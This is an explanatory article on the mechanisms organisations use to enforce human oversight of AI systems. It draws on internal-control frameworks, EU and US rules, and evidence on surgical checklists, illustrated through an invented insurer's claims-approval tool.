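# Mechanisms organisations use to make people carry out their AI oversight duties

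## What is an AI oversight duty, and what is a mechanism for enforcing it?

An AI oversight duty is a named person's or body's responsibility to supervise an AI system or the people who make it. Directors, the engineers who build a system, the staff who check its outputs and the auditors who check the staff all hold such duties. Some duties come from law, others from contracts or company policy. One line in a document is enough to assign a duty, but the person named may lack the time, knowledge or authority to perform it, or may be unwilling to inconvenience others when it requires that.

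A mechanism is any tool or arrangement that prompts or forces people to perform an oversight duty, records whether they did, or tests how well they did it. Examples include a checklist, a bonus rule, an audit visit, and software that won't run until someone signs.

In an invented example, an insurer buys an AI tool that recommends whether to pay, reduce or refuse each claim. A clerk must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. The insurer handles 50,000 claims a year, and 4% of the recommendations, or 2,000, are wrong. Over 250 working days, that averages 200 claims a day, about eight of them with a wrong recommendation.

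The clerk's duty is to catch those eight. The insurer can easily see how many times the clerk clicked "approve". On an average day, a perfect clerk would approve 192 times and refuse eight times, while a clerk who read nothing would approve all 200. The two records look much alike because approving is the right answer 96% of the time.

### Who holds the duties

The clerk in this example is the human overseer, who checks an AI system's outputs while it is in use and can overrule or stop it. Seven other parties also have duties relating to the tool. The board decides how much risk of wrong decisions the insurer will accept, and asks management to show that it is staying within that limit. An executive, such as the head of claims, answers to the board for the results. A system owner, who is a manager below the executive, answers for this one tool and its controls. The insurer's own developers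 set up the tool and change its settings. The vendor that sold it may update the underlying model on its own schedule, and must give the insurer whatever notice and testing the contract requires. An independent reviewer, who was not involved in building or buying the tool, tests it and challenges the owner's claims about it. An internal auditor checks whether all these people carry out their duties, and reports to the board.

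These are the stakeholders in a narrow sense, meaning anyone inside the organisation, or under contract to it, who holds an oversight duty. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) uses the word more widely, for anyone with an interest in what the organisation does, including customers and the public. A policyholder whose claim the insurer wrongly refuses has more to lose than anyone listed above, but is a stakeholder only in the wider sense because they hold no oversight duty.

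### Where the vocabulary comes from

Organisations had this problem with money long before they had it with AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from accounting. The central term is internal control. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint initiative formed in 1985 by five US accounting, auditing and finance associations, did most to define it. COSO published its framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. According to FM magazine's *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted the original as a framework for attesting to internal control over financial reporting under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This gave companies a strong reason to learn it.

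COSO defines internal control as a process, carried out by an organisation's board, management and other staff, that gives reasonable assurance about its operations, reporting and compliance. COSO adds that this assurance is never absolute, and that control depends on what people do at every level and is "not merely about policy and procedure manuals, systems, and forms".

In February 2026 the committee applied its framework to AI systems that produce text, images or code, in COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). The framework has five components, which the US Government Accountability Office has adapted for federal agencies in GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Put together, the two documents describe them like this:

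- The control environment is the foundation, the discipline and structure within which people work, and for generative AI it includes a named owner for each tool and a policy on acceptable use.
- Risk assessment identifies and analyses what could keep the organisation from its objectives, and staff should repeat it before a new model, prompt or data source affects operations.
- Control activities are the actions that bring those risks down to an acceptable level, such as human review of doubtful outputs.
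- Information and communication covers the information people need to play their part, which for AI includes the prompt, the sources and the model version behind an output.
- Monitoring assesses how well the whole arrangement performs over time and gets its faults fixed.

COSO gives several reasons why this older scheme is harder to apply to generative AI. The outputs are probabilistic and can sound confident when they are wrong, so a reviewer should treat each one as a claim that needs evidence. Models and prompts change often, and sometimes a vendor makes the changes. A small error can spread across thousands of transactions before anyone checks. The guidance is detailed and sensible professional advice, but it includes no data on whether organisations that follow it catch more errors.

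### Controls that prevent, detect and correct

A control is a defined action by a person or machine that prevents, detects or corrects a specified failure. The control owner is the named person who is accountable for whether that action happens.

A preventive control acts before harm occurs. COSO describes an AI agent that matches accounting records. The agent posts a match to the books by itself only if the item breaks no policy rule and the agent's confidence score, which estimates how likely the match is to be right, exceeds a threshold that staff have validated. A person reviews everything else. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the results to check that accuracy has not fallen.

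Detective controls find a failure after it has happened. For a tool that reads invoices, COSO suggests checking a sample of its output for accuracy every month. Corrective controls repair the damage or its cause. COSO describes an unnamed legal team that used AI to find termination clauses in contracts. Quarterly monitoring showed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made results worse, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours.

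GAO recognises only preventive and detective controls, and treats the value of a detective control as depending on how quickly somebody corrects the problems it finds. It tells managers to consider prevention first because it is generally the most cost-efficient use of resources. Detection alone would be weak at the insurer. If the reviewer rechecks 200 of the about 4,170 claims the insurer decides each month, more than 95% go unchecked. The sample can give a fair estimate of how many decisions are wrong, but rechecking it will correct very few of them.

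Controls and mechanisms are different, but they overlap. The clerk's approval is a control because it is meant to catch the tool's mistakes. Payment software that releases no money until the clerk has approved is a mechanism because it is meant to make the clerk do the check, though it can only force the clerk to click, not to read before clicking. The monthly sample is both, since it finds wrong decisions and also gives some idea of whether the clerk is checking.

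### Dividing the work

Separation of duties means splitting a process so that no one person controls all of its key steps. In finance, GAO says, different people authorise a transaction, record it, review it and handle the money. COSO applies this to AI by separating the ability to configure a system from the authority to approve or review its outputs. At the insurer, a manager under pressure to clear a backlog might want to let small claims skip the clerk. If the same manager also reviewed the results, they could do this without anyone else knowing. If someone else reviews the results, that person can catch the change. But GAO lists collusion and management override among the things that can defeat any control system.

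A responsibility matrix writes the division down. Its usual name is RACI, after the four entries it allows: responsible (does the task), accountable (answers for it), consulted and informed. COSO recommends one for the parts of an AI system that people can change, such as its prompts and the data it draws on. Part of the insurer's might look like this:

| Task | Clerk | Developer | System owner | Independent reviewer | Head of claims |
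|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or overrule each recommendation | R | – | A | I | I |
| Change the tool's settings | I | R | C | C | A |
| Test a vendor's update before use | I | R | A | C | I |
| Recheck a monthly sample of claims | I | – | I | R | A |

Each row has only one A, so two people cannot each assume the other is accountable for the task. The developer who changes the settings takes no part in rechecking the claims.

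Many companies use a model called the three lines to divide risk management across the organisation. The IIA (2020) dropped "of defense" from the name, partly to show that managing risk also involves seizing opportunities. People in first-line roles deliver the product and manage its risks. At the insurer, these are the clerk, the developers, the system owner and the head of claims. People in second-line roles provide expertise in risk, and monitor and challenge the first line. The independent reviewer is in the second line, as a compliance officer would be. Internal audit is the third line. It answers to the board, makes no management decisions, and does not give assurance on work it was recently responsible for.

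The lines are roles, and one team can hold both first-line and second-line roles. The IIA acknowledges that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. Internal auditors have to provide the independence that second-line reviewers lack.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies the model to companies that develop AI. The first line starts with the manager of a single product or, in a research lab, the senior researcher who leads a project, and responsibility rises to the chief technology or scientific officer. Schuett also collects objections to the model. First-line staff have often had more to gain from profit than from caution. Second-line staff may be too close to the people they are meant to challenge, may know less than they do, and may not realise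 that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. He also cites earlier critics' complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". This could easily happen at the insurer if the clerk skims claims because the reviewer will sample them later, and the reviewer samples lightly because a clerk has already approved every claim.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although in a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals that he cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The nearest evidence concerned internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, for instance, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample is small, and the perceived decline may not be real. The three lines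 are best used to spot unfilled roles, and filling every role proves little about what the people in them do.

### Three ways a duty fails

An oversight duty can fail because nobody holds it, because its holder cannot perform it, or because its holder does not.

Suppose the vendor updates the insurer's tool in March, and the new version misreads a common type of repair invoice. The claims department thought that the developers tested updates, and the developers thought that the vendor did. The update went untested because the task had no owner, not because anyone was lazy or incompetent. GAO would call this a deficiency in design, since a necessary control is missing. "Shadow AI", meaning tools that staff adopt outside formal channels, is a more extreme case, because an organisation cannot assign an owner to a tool it doesn't know it has. COSO recommends running periodic scans or surveys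 to find such tools, then naming an owner for every use.

A person can also hold a duty without the means to perform it. The clerk may see the recommendation but not the photographs of the damage. She may need a supervisor's consent to overrule the tool, or may never have learned what mistakes it tends to make. If she handles all 200 claims herself in a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each. GAO counts it as a deficiency in operation when the person performing a control lacks the authority or competence to do it properly, and COSO says, "Assigning ownership without capability invites failure." Training, access, time and the authority to overrule the tool can fix this problem, but sterner reminders can't.

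The remaining case is a clerk who has the files, training, time and authority to check a claim but approves it without reading it. GAO also classes this as a deficiency in operation, because the control does not operate as designed, but the remedies are different and include reminders, blocks, records, incentives and tests. This failure is the hardest to see from outside. COSO offers a test, written for controls over financial reporting. When an AI system matches entries to documents, the organisation is relying on the AI if a manager approves the match using only the AI's output, but not if the control owner redoes the match, for every item or a sample, and documents the review. By that test, an organisation is relying on the AI when its clerk approves claims using only the tool's summary, and she will approve most of the 2,000 wrong recommendations.

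## Which mechanism is given to which stakeholder?

An insurer could write "ensure human oversight of the claims tool" into a policy and give the job to its claims department. No clerk could tell from that sentence when to act or what to look at, and no auditor could tell whether anyone had complied. A usable assignment settles six points: who acts, what triggers the task, what the person examines, what standard they apply, what evidence they leave, and to whom they escalate a problem. For the clerk who approves the tool's recommendations, the rewritten duty might be:

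- Who acts: the clerk on that day's rota, or her named deputy.
- Trigger: each recommendation, before the insurer pays, reduces or refuses the claim.
- What she examines: the claim form, the policy, the repair invoice and the photographs of the damage, as well as the tool's summary.
- Standard: she approves a payment only if the policy covers the damage in the photographs and the amount is within 10% of the insurer's price list. She approves a refusal only if she can point to the clause that excludes the claim.
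- Evidence: her decision, a list of the documents she opened and, if she overrules the tool, a one-line reason.
- Escalation: she sends any claim she can't settle, and any mistake she sees three times in a week, to the system owner, who must answer within one working day.

If this check takes ten minutes, the insurer's 200 claims a day would need about 33 hours of work, or nearly five clerks on seven-hour days. The need for so many staff was not clear from the vague wording. If the insurer will pay for only two clerks, they can check 84 claims a day, and somebody has to decide which claims get a lighter check. COSO advises organisations to match the amount of human checking to the risk, considering how much an error could matter, how fast the harm could spread and how hard it would be to detect.

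Specifying what triggers a review can matter as much as naming the reviewer. In one of COSO's cases, an accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the tool failed to record the monthly expense. Staff found the omission only when they compared figures at the end of the month, which delayed closing the books. The team then set limits on unexpected differences, and someone now investigates any breach at once. In another of COSO's examples, an AI system assigned audit papers to the wrong reviewer, a junior employee, because someone had filled in the "expertise" field incorrectly.

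COSO adds that a tool's named owner needs both the authority to make changes and accountability for the outcome. If the owner answers for wrong refusals but needs the IT department's consent to switch the tool off, wrong refusals will keep going out while she waits. A developer who can rewrite the tool's instructions but never hears about complaints has little reason to be careful.

The responsibility matrix should also name owners for the tool's prompts and data. COSO includes system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request) and the rules that convert data from one form to another. It also recommends a version history, an approval process and a plan for undoing each change. Prompts are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary text. If somebody adds "treat water damage under €500 as minor" to the system prompt, thousands of decisions could change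 without any change to the code. The insurer's matrix already assigns changes like this one. The system owner would also be responsible for keeping the repair price list up to date, since an old list produces wrong amounts however good the prompt is.

### The insurer's eight stakeholders

This table applies the same approach to everyone with a duty relating to the claims tool. An approval gate is a point that a system may not pass until a named person or body approves it.

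| Stakeholder | Acts when | Mechanism | Record | Escalates to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Every quarter, and after a serious incident | Standing agenda item with a fixed set of figures | Minutes giving the questions, answers and decisions | Regulator, where the law requires it |
| Head of claims | Before launch, and before any change to settings | Approval gate | Signed approval, with test results and staffing plan | Board |
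| System owner | An error or complaint rate crosses a set limit | Alert to one named person who can stop the tool | Log of alerts, causes and repairs | Head of claims |
| Developer | Before changing code, prompts or data | Software that blocks unapproved changes | Version history with author, tester and approver | System owner |
| Vendor | Before each update, and on finding a fault | Contract terms on notice, testing and reversal | Written notice and test results | System owner |
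| Clerk | The tool makes a recommendation | Screen that shows the documents and holds the payment | Decision, documents opened, reason for overruling | System owner |
| Independent reviewer | Every month | Recheck of a sample the reviewer draws | Findings, including disagreements | Head of claims, then board |
| Internal auditor | Every year, and after a major failure | Audit with access to all the records above | Findings, each with an owner and a deadline | Board |

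The board has to set a limit that the people below it can work to. Suppose it allows wrong decisions on no more than 1% of claims, or 500 a year. The tool makes 2,000 wrong recommendations a year, so the clerks must catch at least three in four, assuming they add no mistakes of their own. The independent reviewer can use the same limit. A monthly sample of 200 claims would contain about two wrong decisions if the clerks just met the limit, and about eight if they read nothing. The insurer could require the reviewer to go to the board whenever a sample contains six or more. Clerks who read nothing would trigger this in about four months out of five, while clerks who just meet the limit would trigger it by chance about once in five years.

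Directors can still fail at this if management sends them only flattering figures, such as the number of claims processed. COSO recommends regular reports on adoption, risk indicators, incidents and material changes to high-impact uses. It also says oversight bodies should be able to request independent validation and order corrections. Without independent validation, a board that doubts a figure can only ask the managers who produced it.

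For companies that develop the most capable AI models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes how to divide responsibility at the top. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the duties it covers. The code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it does four things:

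- It gives oversight to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- It makes the executives who run research or product development responsible for managing the risks that their work creates, and they pass parts of this down to operational managers.
- It gives the support and monitoring of risk management to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run the activities that produce the risk.
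- It appoints someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board or independent body that the arrangements are adequate.

Smaller companies may give oversight to one board member. Signatories also agree that their boards and executives will check whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The scheme assigns ownership of a risk to the executives who can slow the work that creates it. At the insurer, this is the head of claims. Her approval gate will fail if she signs to clear a backlog, or if she approves a tool assuming five clerks and then pays for only two. If the staffing plan is attached to the approval, an auditor can easily find the second failure.

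The system owner needs limits that force a decision. In COSO's example, staff must retrain a forecasting model or restore an earlier version when its errors exceed a set tolerance for two periods in a row. A limit like that makes it harder for the owner to delay in the hope that next month will be better. The owner can still set the limit so high that nothing crosses it, so the independent reviewer should have a say in setting it.

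A technical block suits developers because their work already passes through software that can enforce one. The block fails if it covers code but lets anyone with a password change prompts, or if an emergency override becomes routine. The test behind the block must also be run honestly. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends that providers of any size keep their testing teams separate from their design and development teams. In a very small company, this may mean paying an outsider to do the testing.

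The screen can show the clerk the right documents and hold back the payment until she decides. There is separate evidence on whether people in her position catch errors.

The independent reviewer should draw the sample herself, because the claims department could leave out its worst work. COSO recommends having qualified reviewers check important AI outputs and recording any disagreement between them. A long run of reviews with no disagreement may mean that the tool is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped checking its outputs. The internal auditor's most likely mistake is to check that every document in the table exists without checking the work behind any of them.

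### What outside rules require organisations to assign

The AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses one. In the claims example, the vendor is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. Most of the Act's duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, so somebody at the insurer first has to decide whether the claims tool is high-risk. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats routing insurance claims as a use that needs this analysis and advises companies to keep an approved note explaining their conclusion.

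*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers are free to organise their own resources to do so. The article therefore covers who acts and what they need, while the trigger, the standard and the evidence depend largely on the provider's instructions and the deployer's own choices. According to the IAPP, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough, but a chart doesn't show whether a claims clerk has been trained or may overrule the tool.

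Article 26 also obliges the deployer to monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. These duties fall on the organisation as a whole. An insurer can't suspend a tool promptly if none of its staff know who may do so, so the table gives the system owner that power.

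Providers have a matching duty to make oversight possible. The European Union's *Article 14* requires them to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' capacities and limits, monitor their operation and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The law firm DLA Piper explains that overseers must also be able to override outputs and interrupt the system. It advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, so that patterns of disagreement can lead to changes in training or in the model.

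Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this division of labour is lopsided. The Act concentrates on providers and, in their view, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In the insurer's case, the vendor can display an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but the insurer decides whether the clerk has two minutes or ten for each claim.

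The European Commission's *Article 17* requires providers to have a quality management system with twelve elements, from design and testing to incident reporting and record-keeping, plus an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff for all twelve. AESIA suggests who should be responsible for each element, such as a lawyer for the compliance strategy and a member of the quality assurance team for monitoring the product after sale. It also advises providers to write these responsibilities into job descriptions where appropriate. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes a European standard, published in July 2026, that gives providers a more detailed structure for the whole system.

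None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law regulates. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which the code of practice supports, has applied since 2 August 2025 under the European Union's *Article 113*.

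In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instead required federal agencies to create a post. Its 2025 memorandum M-25-21 gave every executive agency without a chief AI officer 60 days to name one, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. At least 57 agencies had already done so by July 2024 under an earlier memorandum. The officer had to both ensure compliance with AI policies and promote the agency's AI strategy. An officer who wants a project to launch may be slow to find that it breaks the rules. The EU code tries to avoid this conflict by keeping the executive who monitors risk out of the business activities that create that risk.

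M-25-21 was stricter about missing safeguards. It required agencies to stop or pause any "high-impact" AI system that didn't meet its minimum practices. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists training and safeguards for human intervention among the minimum practices. Agencies could waive a practice, but had to report the waiver publicly with a justification. This requirement may deter managers who would otherwise skip a safeguard quietly.

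### When a vendor withholds information

The vendor knows what data it used to train its model, which kinds of claim the model handles badly, and when the next update will arrive. The insurer needs this information to oversee the tool, but the vendor may regard it as a trade secret or not want to spend time collecting it.

The AI Act gives the insurer limited help here. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text of Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. If the vendor built its claims tool on another company's language model, the vendor could rely on this rule against that company, but the insurer could not use it against the vendor.

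An organisation can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A personnel department might do the last of these by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a clause in the terms of sale could leave the personnel department with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to meet them.

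Most of the insurer's protection must therefore come from its contract. COSO says that vendors' changes may call for specific notification duties or independent verification. The insurer could ask for 30 days' notice of each update, a list of known weaknesses, and the right to keep using the old version until the new one passes a test. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms.

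It can still test the tool from outside. Suppose it keeps 500 past claims for which experienced staff have established the right decision, and runs them through the tool every night. At the usual error rate of 4%, the tool will get about 20 wrong. If the number jumps to 40, the system owner knows something has changed, even if the vendor announced nothing. The test will miss faults in kinds of claim that the set doesn't contain, so somebody has to keep adding new kinds.

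Organisations also need to check the data a tool draws on. COSO describes a marketing team that used AI to summarise competitors' activity. When one data supplier changed its software interface, its data stopped updating, but the tool kept producing summaries, which left out a major competitor's new product. The team added more data sources, automatic checks on how recent the data was, and human review of summaries used for important decisions.

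Sometimes a vendor will refuse to provide information that no outside test can replace. The head of claims then has to reject the tool, restrict it to claims where a mistake would do little harm, or accept the risk in writing. She should not enter "vendor" in the responsibility matrix beside a task that the contract doesn't oblige the vendor to perform, because the matrix would look complete even though nobody was responsible for the task.

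### When too many people share a duty

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to do less when they know that others could act instead. It can cause an extra check to let more mistakes through. Suppose one clerk working alone catches 75% of the tool's 2,000 wrong recommendations, so that 500 get through. If a second clerk checks every claim just as carefully, and the two don't tend to miss the same mistakes, only 125 get through. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 40%, then 720 get through. The two clerks together do worse than the one working alone if each catches fewer than half of the mistakes. These rates are invented, but they show how much the benefit of a second check depends on the first person still trying.

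The same problem arises when an organisation gives a duty to a group. COSO's sample entry for a list of AI uses names a department, "AP Ops", as the owner. If a warning reaches a department, everyone there can assume that a colleague is handling it. AESIA's suggested allocation gives both data management and risk management to the "CDO [chief data officer] or AI System Owner". This is reasonable in a template for companies of different sizes, but a company that copied it without choosing between the two would have no definite owner for either duty.

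Committees are harder to avoid, because no single person is likely to know all the relevant subjects. COSO recommends that a committee with members from legal, compliance, IT, risk management and business operations approve high-impact uses. But each member may assume that another has read the test results, so the insurer can ask each to certify something different. The lawyer would confirm that the use is lawful, the independent reviewer that the tests support the claimed error rate, and the head of claims that she has enough clerks. The system owner would present the proposal and be responsible for its completeness. AESIA suggests a similar structure for dealing with authorities, with one person in overall charge and specialists handling particular communications.

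Alerts should go to one person at a time. At the insurer, the system owner might have an hour to respond before the alert passes to her deputy, who has another hour before it passes to the head of claims. If the head of claims doesn't respond either, the payment software could stop accepting the tool's recommendations and send every new claim to staff to decide from scratch. The backlog would soon give everyone in the department a reason to find out who should have responded.

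## Do checklists make people check?

The insurer could turn the clerk's duty into a checklist, with separate boxes for opening the claim form, opening the invoice, opening the photographs, and comparing the amount with the price list. She would be less likely to forget the photographs, but she could still tick the box after only glancing at them or without looking at them.

Checklists are most reliable at preventing omissions. Skilled people skip steps they know well because they are tired, interrupted, or used to someone else doing them. A checklist can also make people stop at a set moment and tell one another what might go wrong. This gives junior staff some permission to object, because answering a question that everyone has to answer is easier than interrupting a senior colleague.

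In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a surgeon who became a patient-safety researcher, recalls that he used to write the steps of an unfamiliar operation on a card the night before and memorise them. A colleague later asked why he hadn't posted the card on the wall for everyone to see, and Leape said it had never occurred to him. The card helped him remember the steps, but a nurse who had never seen it couldn't tell him he had missed one.

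A checklist can't give people judgement or authority. An instruction to check that the photographs match the invoice is little use to a clerk who can't tell hail damage from rust. Ticking a box also won't stop a supervisor who routinely reverses her refusals.

### Lists for acting, confirming and investigating

With a "read-do" checklist, people read each line and do what it says before moving to the next. These lists suit rare or urgent tasks with a fixed order. The system owner might need one for switching off the claims tool, with steps to hold payments, tell the clerks, restore the previous version and then call the vendor.

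With a "do-confirm" list, people work from training and memory, then pause to confirm that they have left nothing out. This suits routine work by experienced staff, such as a developer releasing a new prompt. But such a list is easier to abuse, because people tick items afterwards, and a tick looks the same whether or not they did the work.

An impact assessment questionnaire differs from a checklist, though organisations often file the two together. It asks a team to work out whom an AI system could affect, how it could harm them, and what the team will do about it, usually before the organisation builds or buys the system. The insurer's questionnaire might ask which policyholders would suffer most from a wrong refusal. To answer that, the team has to investigate, perhaps by reading old complaints, instead of ticking a box. A knowledgeable reader then has to judge the answer, which is partly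 why many organisations send completed forms to an approval board. If a company shortens the question to "customer impact assessed: yes/no", it saves time, but the team no longer has to investigate.

### The surgical evidence

The best evidence on checklists comes from operating rooms. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are facts, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others make people talk, as when everyone gives their name and role, or the surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss.

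Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing it, which took between a week and a month, and 3,955 patients afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half and major complications by more than a third. But in the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance.

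The researchers also tracked six basic safety steps, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. Staff completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% afterwards. Behaviour changed, but staff still missed at least one step for 43% of patients.

Results from individual hospitals suggest that the improvements had more than one cause. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the list worked by preventing omissions. At another, staff already completed all six steps for 94% of patients and that rate did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The conversations may have helped there, or the cause may have been unconnected with the list. Three of the eight hospitals also had to change where staff gave antibiotics,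 so some of the benefit may have come from reorganising the work.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from July 2010 made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist. Neither deaths nor complications fell by a statistically significant amount.

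| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Evidence that staff used the list | Researchers' data on six safety steps | Hospitals' own reports |

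### Why the results differed

Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop the list, argues in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small to show whether the 9% fall in deaths was real, partly because a fifth of the procedures were eye operations, which almost nobody dies from. Urbach and colleagues maintain that 200,000 operations were enough to detect the large effects that earlier studies had found.

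They are both right. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range almost rules out a halving of deaths in hospitals like Ontario's, but it is consistent with an 18% fall, which Gawande says a US Veterans Administration programme achieved at 74 hospitals by combining the checklist with a day of team training.

Gawande also suspects that many Ontario teams weren't using the list. Hospitals reported using it for at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but an operating-room nurse often decided whether a team had completed it. He writes that British hospitals reported almost universal adoption, while observers found staff following critical elements in only 9% of cases. Leape likewise wrote, in an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, that "gaming is universal" and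 that the list probably failed because staff didn't actually use it.

It is plausible that death rates stay flat because people don't use the checklist, but if we always explain flat rates that way while counting falling rates in the checklist's favour, no result could count against it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, complain that few of their critics considered whether the checklist does less than the first study suggested. The benefit in that study was larger than the combined effect of the checklist's components. Many items, such as marking the site of the operation, had long been standard in North America, so there were fewer omissions to prevent.

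The design of the first study could also have exaggerated the benefit. It compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so some other improvement during that time could have been mistaken for an effect of the checklist. Staff may also have worked more carefully if they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit the first problem. On the second, they found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but staff without an observer could still have known about the study.

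Comparing patients whose teams did and didn't finish the list creates a different problem, because teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, when patients are sicker. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, staff fully completed the list for 39% of operations, and those patients' odds of dying were less than a quarter of the odds before the hospital introduced it. For patients whose teams left the list blank, the odds were more than 50% higher than before. Much of this gap probably reflects how ill the patients were.

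Leape blames the way Ontario introduced the list. In his AHRQ PSNet interview, he contrasts it with a Michigan project in which 68 hospitals used a checklist to prevent infections from central lines, tubes that doctors place in large veins. Each hospital's chief executive signed a letter of commitment, and staff spent five months on training and data collection before they started. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also ran an educational programme or other special effort, and more intensive training doesn't guarantee success. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US programme with team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery halved there, but deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%.

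A halving of deaths therefore probably overestimates what a typical hospital in a rich country could expect. A smaller benefit is still plausible, mainly where staff had been skipping important steps.

### Ticked items and completed items

A hospital's checklist records can differ widely from what its staff do. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, studied video recordings of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room, where a nurse ticked off a local 28-item version of the checklist on a computer. The nurses recorded an average of 89% of the items as completed, but the videos showed that teams completed 47%.

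The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse's silent check of the equipment did not count. The video figure therefore underestimates checking, but it is a fair measure of whether the team talked through the items. The pause before the first cut covered eight items and typically lasted about 40 seconds. In nine operations the team never held the final pause, but the records showed only about three such omissions. The staff had all consented to being filmed, and practice may be worse where nobody is recording.

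Turning a paper list into software doesn't solve this. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian study of 212 operations on blood vessels, in which teams completed fewer items with an electronic list than with a paper one. Raters saw no significant difference in how well the teams communicated. Teams with more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the list. A nurse who reads out a question can't make a surgeon wait for the answer if the surgeon considers it a waste of time.

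### Checklists for AI

Some organisations turned to AI ethics checklists because their published principles were too abstract for staff to apply. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. They concluded that such a list could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and empower individuals already pressing for fairness. They also expected its success to depend on the organisation's culture, much as Leape argues about surgery. The study gathered practitioners' needs and concerns but didn't measure whether teams that used the list built fairer systems.

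A more recent example is the Institute of Directors' *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, which gives British company directors sets of questions under 12 principles, revised for 2025. Directors could verify some of the answers by asking for a document, such as those on whether the company has an up-to-date inventory of its AI systems, including those inside suppliers' products, and whether the risk register covers AI. But another question is whether the company's ethical principles are "clearly articulated", and no one could disprove a yes. The Institute calls its checklists "reflective", and a vague question can still start a useful discussion, but a yes in the minutes is poor evidence that the discussion took place.

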